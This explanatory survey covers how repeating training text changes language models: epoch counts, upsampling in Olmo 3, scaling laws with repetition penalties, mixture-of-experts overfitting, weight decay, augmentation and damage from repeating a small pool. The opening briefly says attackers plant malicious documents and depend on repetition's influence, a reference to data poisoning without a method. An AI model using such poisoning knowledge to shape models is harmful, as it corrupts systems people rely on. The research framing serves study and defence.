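# How repeating training data changes what language models memorize and how they behave

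## How training text comes to be repeated, and what can be measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a corpus of web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers that can run to trillions of words. Until a few years ago, they mostly trained the model on each document once. Now good text is getting scarce, and developers also want some texts to count for more than others, so a model may train on one document once and another seven times. Repetition can help a model learn what a document contains. It can also lead the model to reproduce the document word for word, use computing power for little gain, or let a few documents strongly influence the model's behavior. Developers adding helpful documents and attackers planting malicious ones both rely on this influence, and both want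 to know how few documents they need.

### Training stages and loss

Most training text goes into the first stage, pretraining. The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of their training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The models then train on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to get used to long documents. At this point they can continue a text but do not yet behave like assistants. In post-training, the developers teach them to do so with example answers (supervised fine-tuning), pairs of a better and a worse answer (preference training), and rewards for good solutions to set tasks (reinforcement learning).

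The training stage matters a good deal for a small collection of documents. Ten million tokens, seen once, make up about 0.0002% of Olmo 3's pretraining data but 0.01% of its midtraining data, a share about sixty times larger. Ettinger and colleagues preferred to save small, valuable sources for midtraining because such sources might make no difference in pretraining.

The basic exercise in pretraining and midtraining is next-token prediction. Given the beginning of a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program checks how much probability went to the token that really does follow, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that this token would have been slightly more probable. The loss measures the error. For a document of n tokens it is

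loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

where the sum runs over the document. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and at 99% the loss is 0.01. Each exposure, meaning each occasion on which the model trains on a document, pushes the parameters toward the same words again. The loss on a repeated document therefore tends to fall, and that fall alone is no evidence that the model has learned anything it can use elsewhere.

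### Where the repetition comes from

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* (2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That is far more than Olmo 3's six trillion, but some kinds of text run out much sooner. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) gives 100 million tokens as a realistic order of magnitude for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering one web corpus.

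The simplest way to repeat training text is to go through the whole corpus more than once. Each full pass is called an epoch. Most large models before 2023 were trained for a single epoch, with exceptions such as the science model Galactica, which was trained for 4.25. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to about four epochs works almost as well as training on fresh text, and this has since become a rule of thumb.

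Developers also upsample the text they value most, repeating it so that it makes up a larger share of training. For Olmo 3's web text, the team removed duplicates, sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics, scored each page's quality with an automatic classifier, and divided each topic into 20 tiers by score. For each topic, they then computed a curve that sets how often each tier appears in training. The bottom 40% of pages are excluded, and higher tiers appear more often, up to a maximum of seven times. In the example curve that Ettinger and colleagues print, the top 5% of pages appear seven times.

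They compared this with a simpler policy of keeping only the best pages and repeating them all equally. In trials with one-billion-parameter models, the curve did better than every version of the simpler policy. On coding tasks, its error was 0.72 bits per byte (a measure related to the loss, where lower is better), against 0.88 for the best simple filter. The trial is reasonable evidence for the curve as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of repetition, because the curve also keeps a wide range of middling pages that a strict filter discards.

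Other teams have settled on quite different amounts of repetition. Reflection AI adopted the same framework for its web text but capped repetition at about two passes. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of 1.73 epochs for the whole run, with code at 2.32 and scientific and technical text at 2.11. *K2-V2* (2025) used the number of copies of a document on the web as a rough sign of its quality. Its developers removed duplicates, then reintroduced repetition by giving a weight of three to documents with two to five copies and a weight of ten to those with more than a thousand. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes repeating both the best web text and machine-reworded text, so the same content can recur both word for word and in reworded form. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that a hand-designed mixture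 had repeated its most valued subsets too much, so the team switched to keeping more of the web and letting an automated procedure set the proportions.

Some repetition is unintended, because the web is full of copies. When the Olmo 3 team removed exact duplicates from 38.7 billion web pages, 12.8 billion were left. Removing near-copies reduced that to 9.8 billion, but the team searched for them separately in 32 parts of the corpus, so two nearly identical pages in different parts could both survive. The makers of FineWeb, a widely used web corpus, deduplicated each snapshot of the web separately, and *ManufactuBERT* (2025) notes that many copies remain across snapshots. *OPEN-1B* (2026) planned its training so that no document would appear twice, but it drew on two overlapping web datasets and left the near-duplicates in.

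Whole-document matching also misses site templates, quotations and copied code that recur inside otherwise different pages, a problem that *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) addresses. Text that repeats the same meaning in different words is even harder to detect. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 web documents into Chinese, French and German and compared the parameter adjustments that each original and its translation would cause. In weak models, these adjustments were often no more alike than those from two unrelated English documents. The more capable the model, the more closely the adjustments matched in direction, so for a strong model, training on a translation partly repeats training on the original. This experiment measured the direction of single adjustments.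 To study the effect on finished models, the researchers used exact copies instead, because they could not train models large enough for translations to act as repeats.

A repeat count in a technical report is best read as a minimum, because the model may have trained on the same passage, or the same content, more often than the developers know.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

People tend to lump the effects of repetition together as "learning" or "memorizing". Suppose a training corpus contains this invented item:

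> On 3 March the AI scheduling assistant at the port of Orlund found that it had booked two ships into Berth 14. It told the harbourmaster at once, before anyone had asked.

Researchers could look for at least four different changes in a model that trained on it.

- **Held-out loss** is the model's loss on text that it never trained on, and it is the standard measure of generalization in pretraining. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, for instance, set aside about 150 million tokens and kept them out of all training data. Two sentences about Orlund would not move this number visibly.
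- **Verbatim memorization** is the ability to reproduce the item word for word. The test is to supply "On 3 March the AI scheduling assistant at the port of" and see what follows.
- **Usable knowledge** of the fact shows when the model answers a question in different words, such as which berth at Orlund had two bookings.
- **Disposition** is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones that look nothing like the training text. Here the test might put the model in charge of a payroll, wait for it to make a mistake, and check whether it reports the mistake unasked.

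Any of these can change without the others. A model might recite the item perfectly but be unable to answer the question about the berth, because it has learned a string of words that it produces only when given the opening phrase. In the planted-text experiments in *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), models recovered personal details from biographies far more reliably when the prompt reproduced the preceding text than when it gave only the person's name. Another model, trained on five reworded accounts, might answer questions about Berth 14 but be unable to recite any of the accounts. A third could do both and still hide its payroll errors, since learning that an assistant in a story admitted a mistake doesn't ensure that a model will admit its own. A fourth, trained once on each of thousands of such stories, might report its errors more often while remembering nothing about Orlund.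 Held-out loss could be the same for all four models.

Evidence about one outcome is weak evidence about another. An experiment that finds verbatim recall after a certain number of exposures doesn't show how many exposures would change a model's disposition. A flat held-out loss doesn't rule out such a change either.

### Document influence

To claim that a document changed a model is to compare two models, one trained with the document and one trained without it. Document influence is the difference between them on some chosen measurement:

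influence = (average score after training with k copies) − (average score after training with none)

Each average covers several training runs, because chance factors such as document order also affect the score. The same comparison works between two different numbers of copies, such as four and sixteen.

Retraining a large model to measure the effect of a single web page is too expensive to be practical. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which would cost about $2.75 million at rental prices.

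The easier alternative is to find texts that a finished model can recite, then count how often they occur in the corpus. But texts with many copies differ from other texts in other ways too. Software licences are formulaic, so a model could predict much of one from general patterns in legal prose. Famous speeches are quoted and discussed all over the web. Wei and colleagues observe that it is hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because the sentence is simple or because training repeated it. The count may also be wrong, because deduplication misses many near-copies.

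Researchers can avoid most of this confounding by planting texts at random. They collect many texts of one kind and randomly assign each to appear in the corpus never, once, or many times. The groups are then alike on average in simplicity, fame and everything else except the repeat count. The group with no copies shows how well the model would have done without training on the texts. A single training run gives an estimate for every repeat count, but each estimate is an average over texts of that kind and doesn't measure the influence of any particular text.

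Randomly assigning texts within one training run works only when each text has its own score, as it does for recitation or knowledge of a fact. Held-out loss and behavioural dispositions belong to the model as a whole, so one run produces only one value of each. To measure how a set of documents affects them, researchers have to train separate models with and without it. This takes far more compute and usually leaves them with only a few runs to compare.

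### Exposures and share

Two quantities describe how heavily a subset of documents figures in training. Exposures are how many times the model trains on each document. Share is the fraction of all training tokens that comes from the subset. One equation, which *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) sets out in similar terms, ties them together:

repeat count = share × total training tokens ÷ unique tokens in the subset

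Take a corpus of 100 billion tokens that includes a subset of one billion.

| Training plan | Exposures per subset document | Total training tokens | Subset's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything once | 1 | 100 billion | 1% |
| Whole corpus four times | 4 | 400 billion | 1% |
| Subset four times, the rest once | 4 | 103 billion | 3.9% |
| Everything once, plus 400 billion tokens of other text | 1 | 500 billion | 0.2% |

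Repeating the whole corpus quadruples each document's exposures but leaves its share of the training data unchanged, because every other document is repeated equally. Repeating only the subset raises both its exposures and its share. If the model then behaves differently, either increase could be the cause, and an experiment has to hold one of them fixed to tell which. The last row shows dilution, in which the subset's share drops to a fifth although the model sees each of its documents as often as before.

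Real training mixtures usually change both how many times a text is repeated and what share of the training data it makes up. Olmo 3's developers had 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and repeated them to get 152 billion tokens of training data, so the model saw each page about four and a half times on average. The pages made up 0.4% of the available text and 2.6% of the training mix.

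The same share of training data can reflect very different repeat counts. Chudnovsky and colleagues point out that a tenth of training can consist of 1% of the corpus repeated 10 times or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times. *Daedalus-150M* (2026) describes a set of everyday conversations that held only about 400,000 tokens. Making it 2% of the small model's 59.9-billion-token run would have required about 3,000 passes through it. The developers instead capped every source at four epochs and gave the freed share to larger sources.

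The ratio of tokens to parameters relates the amount of training to the size of the model. It counts all training tokens, including repeats. A ratio of about 20 is usually considered the best use of a fixed amount of computing power on fresh text, so a model with one billion parameters would train on about 20 billion tokens. Extra epochs raise the ratio without adding new text.

Small-scale trials can miss the effects of repetition because the repeat count in the equation depends on the length of the training run. If the run is cut to a tenth of its length while the pool of documents and the shares stay the same, the repeat count also falls to a tenth. Text that the full-size model will see several times is then rarely repeated in the trial. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* addressed this by shrinking the pool in proportion to the training run, so that the small models passed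 through each source about as often as the large one would.

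## Repeating the whole corpus

Repeating an entire corpus is the simplest kind of repetition to study because every document is repeated equally often. Nearly all the experiments measure held-out loss, so they show how much another pass over the same text still improves a model's predictions on unseen text, and when further passes start to make them worse. These results provide a baseline for judging what happens when developers or attackers repeat only a few documents.

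### Where the four-epoch rule comes from

The rule of thumb that four epochs work almost as well as fresh text comes from more than 400 training runs by Muennighoff and colleagues. Their models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters and trained for up to 1,500 epochs. Each epoch covered all of the available text, reshuffled. In the key comparison, they kept computation fixed and changed only how much of the text was unique. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that went through 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

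They summarized the results by extending the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The remaining letters are constants fitted to training runs.

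The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. To allow for repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D with a smaller quantity, effective data:

effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs, and R* is a decay constant estimated at about 15, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. Excess parameters are discounted in a similar way.

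Under the formula, training for four epochs on a corpus of 10 billion tokens (40 billion tokens in total) is equivalent to training on 37.2 billion fresh tokens. Sixteen epochs (160 billion tokens) are equivalent to 105 billion fresh tokens, and 40 epochs (400 billion tokens) are equivalent to 149 billion. More epochs can't raise the equivalent above 160 billion.

### When further passes do harm

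Additional epochs can make a model worse in real training runs, but in this formula they can at worst have no effect. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained models for 44 epochs, the loss rose midway through training, and the formula significantly underestimated the final loss. They acknowledged the discrepancy and expected that suitable regularization (any technique that stops a model from fitting its training text too closely) could prevent the rise.

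An effective-data formula treats a repeated run as a fresh run on some amount of text between U and D, so no choice of constants would let it predict a result worse than a single epoch on the same text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) could compare 80 of their repeated runs with a single epoch on the same amount of text, and 21 of the 80 did worse.

Repetition harms the prediction of some tokens more than others. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, continued training an existing model on 100 million tokens of mathematical text for up to 180 epochs. Its accuracy on mathematical problems peaked at around 50 epochs and then fell sharply. On held-out text, the loss on the most predictable half of the tokens stayed near zero throughout, while the loss on the hardest quarter fell at first and then climbed.

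Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, built the harm into the formula. They fitted the Chinchilla law to runs of one epoch, used it to predict longer runs as if every repeated token were fresh, and looked at how far the real loss exceeded the prediction. The excess grew faster than in proportion to the number of extra passes. It was also larger for bigger models and smaller corpora. Their simplest version adds one term with one new constant, P:

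loss = E + A/N^α + B/(R × U)^β + P × (R−1) × N/U

Repeated tokens still reduce the third term as much as new tokens would, but the fourth term adds a penalty for overfitting, which is when a model fits its training text at the expense of other text. In a fuller version with four constants, the penalty can rise more steeply.

They then tested whether the fuller version leads to better choices. They used each formula to choose a model size and number of epochs for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, and trained all three models. The plain Chinchilla law gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and that model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 20.4. The effective-data formula gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, and its model reached 19.3. The formula with the penalty gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, and its model reached 17.7. This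 formula also did best at the two smaller budgets they tried. These results are better evidence than a close fit to old runs, since a formula can fit past results well and still lead to the wrong choice of model.

Muennighoff and colleagues had given nearly the opposite advice: as computation grows, increase the number of epochs slightly faster than the number of parameters. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the base formula. The earlier team had borrowed its constants from another group's training runs, and those constants explained only 71% of the variation among their own single-epoch runs, which involve no repetition. Refitting the constants raised this to 99% and brought the two analyses into agreement.

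### The value and the cost of a repeated token

A team that has run out of text might want to know whether to keep training after the first pass, and how much more text would help. The two questions need different baselines, and Chai and Xiong measured both on the same models.

Their data-matched baseline is a model of the same size trained once on the same text. From it they calculate the value of a repeated token. They find how many fresh tokens would give the same loss as the repeated run, call that number U_eq, and compute

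value = (U_eq − U) ÷ (D − U)

where D is all the training tokens, repeats included. A value of 1 means that repeats were as good as fresh text, and 0 means that they added nothing. In one run, a 59-million-parameter model went through 25 billion tokens twice and reached a loss of 1.0308 bits per byte. By their estimate, a single pass would have needed 46.2 billion fresh tokens to do as well. The 25 billion repeated tokens did the work of about 21.2 billion fresh ones, a value of 0.85. That number is less exact than it looks. More text barely lowers the loss at this point, so a measurement error of 0.002 bits per byte could put the value anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

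Their main experiment was a grid of 175 runs on filtered web text, with models from 23 million to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, and 1 to 16 epochs. Across the grid, a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. The value of later epochs depended heavily on the training budget. With 5 tokens per parameter, the value fell from about 0.9 at two epochs to zero or below at eight, while with 300 it fell only to about 0.65. These values are averages over all the repeated tokens, so the last pass is worth less than the average.

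The compute-matched baseline is a model trained once on as many fresh tokens as the repeated run processed in total. The cost of repetition is the extra loss compared with that model, and across the grid it follows

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (R−1) × N/U

The variable z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. The simplest penalty of Lovelace and colleagues uses the same ratio. The exponent is close to 1, so doubling z roughly doubles the penalty from repetition.

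Chai and Xiong also define a critical epoch count, at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average. It is approximately

critical epoch count = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This comes to four or five epochs for budgets up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Model size hardly affects the number of epochs when tokens per parameter are fixed.

A model with 300 million parameters and a corpus of 6 billion unique tokens falls inside their grid:

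| | 4 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (D) | 24 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter (D/N) | 80 | 240 |
| z | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Extra loss compared with fresh text | 0.0027 bits per byte | 0.0107 bits per byte |
| Critical epoch count | 7.7 | 10.1 |

Four epochs is well below the critical count and 12 is above it. Training for longer also raises D, so the critical count moves as epochs are added, and for this model and corpus the two numbers meet at about 9.5 epochs. (The calculation uses 300 million for N throughout. Strictly, z also counts the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, which would raise both costs by about a fifth.)

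The loss penalty for 12 epochs is only a hundredth of a bit per byte, even though the repeated tokens are worth less than half as much as fresh ones. This is again because the loss curve is nearly flat. Even 66 billion more fresh tokens would improve this model only slightly, so a tiny gap in loss corresponds to tens of billions of tokens.

The loss does not necessarily start to rise once training passes the critical count. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model on one billion unique tokens, about 17 per parameter, and saw no clear upturn in loss by 64 epochs. In the example above, a team with spare computing power could well gain something from a twelfth pass.

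The advice changes if the team can also choose the model's size. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted formula predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. With one billion, it predicts the lowest loss at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Adding parameters or epochs beyond those points raises the predicted loss. The prediction covers only the grid, though, and the large models with few epochs that Lovelace and colleagues recommend lie outside it, at fewer than 5 training tokens per parameter.

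### Do larger models tolerate less repetition?

Published answers conflict, mostly because the experiments hold different things fixed. The cost depends on N/U. If the corpus stays the same while the model grows, each parameter has less unique text behind it and the cost goes up. If the corpus grows along with the model, N/U stays where it was. Chai and Xiong ran all three of the usual designs:

| What stays fixed as the model grows | What happened |
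|---|---|
| Unique tokens (1 billion) | The lowest loss came after 15.3 epochs at 127 million parameters and after 3.6 at 2 billion |
| Unique tokens per parameter (2.5) | The lowest loss came after 3.7 to 4.4 epochs at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter (20), with half of them from text repeated eight times | The extra loss fell from 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters to 0.022 at 1.2 billion |

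The small improvement in the last row also fits the formula, because embeddings make up a smaller part of a large model, so z falls slightly. So a larger model needs fewer epochs when trained on the same text, but a developer who scales up the corpus along with the model can keep roughly the same number.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, also found that larger models reach their lowest loss earlier on a fixed corpus. Their results fit Chai and Xiong's exponents less well. When they varied the corpus from 10 million to 100 million tokens at one model size, the best stopping point stayed between 9 and 14 epochs, whereas the curve Chai and Xiong fitted to their own fixed-corpus runs would imply roughly a threefold change. The direction of the effect seems solid, but the exponents probably apply only to one training recipe.

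### Whether larger corpora can be repeated more

The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues uses a decay constant of 15 for every corpus. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that the constant should grow with the size of the corpus. They study the effective reuse rate, which is how many times larger a corpus would have to be for one pass over it to match K passes over the original. If every repeat were as good as fresh text, the rate would equal K.

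They prove their main result for linear regression, a model simple enough to analyze exactly. In the standard case, the reuse rate stays close to K as long as K is much smaller than the logarithm of the number of examples. For larger K, it levels off at a ceiling that grows with that logarithm. When a few features are common and most are rare, as with words in language, the ceiling can grow faster, as a power of the number of examples.

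Intuitively, repetition can remove the error that comes from too little training, but not the error that comes from a limited sample. A larger sample leaves less of the second error, so the model can benefit from more passes before that error dominates.

They then trained a language model with 300 million parameters on corpora of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, for 100 epochs each. The reuse rate took longer to fall to three quarters of the epoch count on larger corpora, but the difference was at most a couple of epochs over the tenfold range. The logarithm in the theorem also depends on the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) staying constant. Most real training runs lower it toward the end, and the researchers note that the reuse rate may then behave differently.

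Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, report the opposite trend. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and let the decay constant vary with model size and unique tokens per parameter. The constant fell as either increased. Extrapolating, they conclude that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and that fewer epochs are better for larger models or more unique data.

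The disagreement can be quite small for a single configuration. In the example of 300 million parameters and 6 billion tokens, the constants fitted by Qin and colleagues give repeated tokens a value of about 0.76 at 4 epochs and 0.42 at 12. Chai and Xiong's critical count also puts the value below one half at 12 epochs. Both studies are less optimistic here than the 2023 formula, whose fixed constant of 15 gives 0.91 at 4 epochs and 0.71 at 12.

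They still disagree about the trend. Qin and colleagues inferred the value of a repeat from a fitted law, and where the loss curve is flat, a tiny error in the fit causes a large error in the value. Chai and Xiong found no consistent trend when they applied that method to their own runs, but in the curves they measured directly, the value rose with tokens per parameter. This favours Chai and Xiong's account, at least for training without weight decay, a technique that keeps parameters close to zero. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay to be much stronger than usual, and the trend may be different under that recipe.

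### Spacing and the kind of text

Runs with the same model size, corpus and number of epochs can end with very different held-out losses if they repeat the data in different orders. Chai and Xiong cut a billion-token corpus into pieces and trained models of 59 million to 511 million parameters on it in different orders. In the usual order, the model goes through the whole corpus before it returns to any piece, while in consecutive replay it trains on each piece several times in a row before moving on. Consecutive replay raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, more than forty times the increase from the 12 epochs in the example above. Shuffling the pieces within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01.

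Consecutive replay also nearly removed the gap between the model's loss on its training text and on new text, even though the model was much worse. Researchers often take a large gap as a sign of overfitting and a small one as a sign that training went well.

The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven sources. Results improved on every source up to four or eight epochs, but by 16 epochs the loss on code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. Loss generally rose more on sources with a more predictable mix of tokens. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated mathematical text could largely replace unique mathematical text, but Wikipedia text lost much of its usefulness when repeated more than twice. An epoch count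 that works for a general web corpus may therefore be too high for one of its parts.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the evidence so far comes from dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent large models instead use a mixture of experts, where each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Such a model can have a very large number of parameters but use only a fraction of them on each token.

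Mixture-of-experts models overfit sooner than dense models when their training data is repeated. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types with the same number of active parameters and the same total training tokens, while varying how many tokens were unique. At 80 million active parameters, the dense models showed little damage after eight passes through their text, while the mixture-of-experts models got noticeably worse from four passes. The mixture-of-experts models kept their usual advantage over dense models up to 16 passes, but had fallen well behind at 32.

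The effect of repetition seems to depend on a model's total parameters rather than its active ones. A dense model with 200 million parameters responded to repetition about as strongly as mixture-of-experts models with 158 million and 244 million total parameters, even though only 80 million of theirs were active. This fits the idea that the harm from repetition depends on unique tokens per parameter, but another result fits it less well. When the models trained on four times as many tokens at the same repeat counts, the curves looked much the same, whereas Chai and Xiong's law would have predicted less than a quarter of the harm.

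Jha and colleagues suspect that the router contributes to the overfitting. Which tokens go to which expert is largely fixed early in training, so each expert trains on much the same small portion of the corpus on every pass. They found that greater expert specialization was correlated with more overfitting, but this doesn't show that specialization causes it.

In their runs, the 80-million-parameter dense model had a training loss below 0.01 after 512 passes over its corpus. It assigned about 99% probability to each correct token, so it had nearly memorized the text.

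The four-epoch rule comes from dense models, so it may be too generous for mixture-of-experts models with a high total parameter count.

### What regularization and augmentation change

All these epoch counts depend on how strongly the training procedure discourages overfitting. The standard tool for this is weight decay, usually set to 0.1, but Chai and Xiong used none.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing power. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even at its best number of epochs. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a 150-million-parameter model and 3.2, about thirty times the usual value, for the two largest. With this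 tuning, loss fell steadily as model size increased, approaching an estimated floor of 3.43.

Strong weight decay made it worthwhile to train a much bigger model on the same text, but the best number of epochs was still only 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones.

Lovelace and colleagues measured the same effect in their penalty term, whose constant fell by about 70% when they raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0. The stronger setting also made models worse when they trained for only one epoch, so it helps only with enough computation and scarce enough data.

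Kim and colleagues got further by training several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaging their predictions (ensembling). An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated floor for a single model of any size. Extrapolating to an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models, they estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. More practically, they trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83% of the improvement.

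Yang and colleagues offer an explanation for why averaging helps with repeated text in particular. In a simplified model of training, the expected error of an ensemble of K models is

ensemble error = shared error + (single-model error − shared error) ÷ K

The error that all members of an ensemble share comes largely from their limited training data. The rest of the error differs from member to member. In the paper's analysis, only this differing part keeps growing late in training, and averaging K members divides it by K, so an ensemble can train for more epochs before its loss starts to rise. Experiments with small language models were consistent with this, and four models together reached a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width.

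Augmentation takes another route, by changing the text a little each time the model trains on it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model on only 75 million tokens. Without augmentation, the loss was lowest at epoch 16, at 4.015, and rose from then on. They tried several changes:

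- Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones, while still asking for the original text, lowered the minimum to 3.841 at epoch 28.
- Training on half of the sequences backwards gave 3.910 at epoch 32.
- Sometimes asking for a token a few places ahead gave 3.870 at epoch 60.
- Cutting a sequence into parts and asking for the middle last gave 3.947, but still at epoch 16, and the loss then climbed steeply.

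Some of these changes interfered with each other. Combining 15% random replacement with predicting further ahead gave only 3.995, probably because the noise destroyed the nearby context needed for the harder prediction. With 5% replacement, the first three changes worked well together and reached 3.805 at epoch 68.

It is unclear how much of this benefit would remain with better tuning. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033, whereas Kim and colleagues found 0.8 best for a model of the same size, though on a larger corpus. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. On 100 million unique tokens, strong weight decay and retuning alone lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. They then added a second training objective, in which the model predicts the next token with random parts of the input masked.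 This lowered the loss of every model they tried, but only by 0.006 at 72 million parameters and about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. They estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, but it requires an extra pass through the model for every batch.

Augmentation can also hurt performance when the data is repeated little or not at all. Chai and Xiong randomly varied how they split words into tokens, so the model saw a repeated passage in a slightly different form each time. This raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte with one epoch and by 0.010 with four, but lowered it by 0.154 with 16.

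The gains were larger for mixture-of-experts models. Jha and colleagues found that with strong masking, these models again beat dense ones, even beyond 64 passes. No method they tried did as well as training on the same amount of unique text.

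## Repeating a small part of the corpus many times

Training on a whole corpus for a few passes does a model little harm. More often, though, developers repeat only part of the corpus. This can raise held-out loss by much more than the repeated part's share of training would suggest, and the damage is greatest at an intermediate number of repeats.

### Ninety percent fresh text, ten percent repeated

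Most later work on this question builds on an experiment by Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained models of various sizes, up to about a billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Of these, 90 billion came from text that appeared only once, and the other 10 billion came from repeating a small pool of text drawn at random from the same corpus. They varied the size of the pool, and with it the number of repeats. Because the repeated share stayed at 10%, any difference between these runs comes from how concentrated the repetition was.

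Repeating a pool a few times did little damage, as did repeating a tiny pool a great many times. The 800-million-parameter model did worst when a pool of about 100 million tokens (0.1% of the training total) was repeated about 100 times. Its held-out loss was then nearly as high as that of a 340-million-parameter model trained without the repeats. If the 10 billion repeated tokens had merely taught the model nothing, its loss would have been much lower, close to that of the same model trained on only the other 90 billion tokens. So the repeated text must have made the model worse at predicting other text.

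The most damaging repeat count depends on the size of the model. At 1,220 repeats, models with 10 million to 100 million parameters performed like clean models 0.55 times their size, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. At 122 repeats, models below 100 million parameters showed almost no damage, and models with around a billion showed the most. A team that tested 122 repeats on small models could therefore wrongly conclude that the same number was safe for a larger one.

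The damage also grows quickly with the repeated share. These are the worst cases at each share:

| Share of training tokens from the repeated pool | Reduction in effective model size |
|---|---|
| 3% | at most 1.15 times |
| 10% | about 2 times |
| 50% | about 10 times |
| 90% | 73 times |

At a 1% share, the results were too noisy for Hernandez and colleagues to use in their fits.

### Why a middle repeat count does the most damage

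Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, repeated ones included. Hernandez and colleagues use round numbers: a model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0, a model half that size has a loss of about 2.2, and text that a model has fully memorized has a loss of 0. Suppose that the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its data and, in exchange, gets as bad as the smaller model on the rest. Its average loss is

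0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is slightly better than 2.0. By the measure that training optimizes, this is an improvement, even though the model has become much worse at predicting new text.

This trade occurs only with repeated pools of certain sizes. A model that sees a very large pool twice hasn't seen it often enough to memorize it, and may also lack the capacity. It can easily memorize a tiny pool, but this uses so little capacity that its performance on other text hardly drops. It can memorize a pool of intermediate size only by using much of its capacity. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the damage peaks at these intermediate sizes. In support, they found that it was greatest at about the point where the loss on the repeated pool approached zero, so developers can treat a loss near zero on repeated data as a warning sign.

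The change in held-out loss during training fits this too. When 90% of the tokens came from the pool, the loss fell at first, rose in the middle of training, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. When the share was 50%, the loss stayed flat for a long stretch instead of rising.

The part about capacity is harder to confirm. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, which gives a model with 800 million parameters a capacity of 2.9 billion bits. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to about 2.9 bits per token, so storing everything the model could not already predict about a pool of 100 million tokens would take about 290 million bits. That is a tenth of the model's capacity, which seems too little to halve its effective size. But the paper measured capacity by training models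 on random strings until they could hold no more. A model in ordinary training may store text much less efficiently, in which case the pool would take up more of its capacity.

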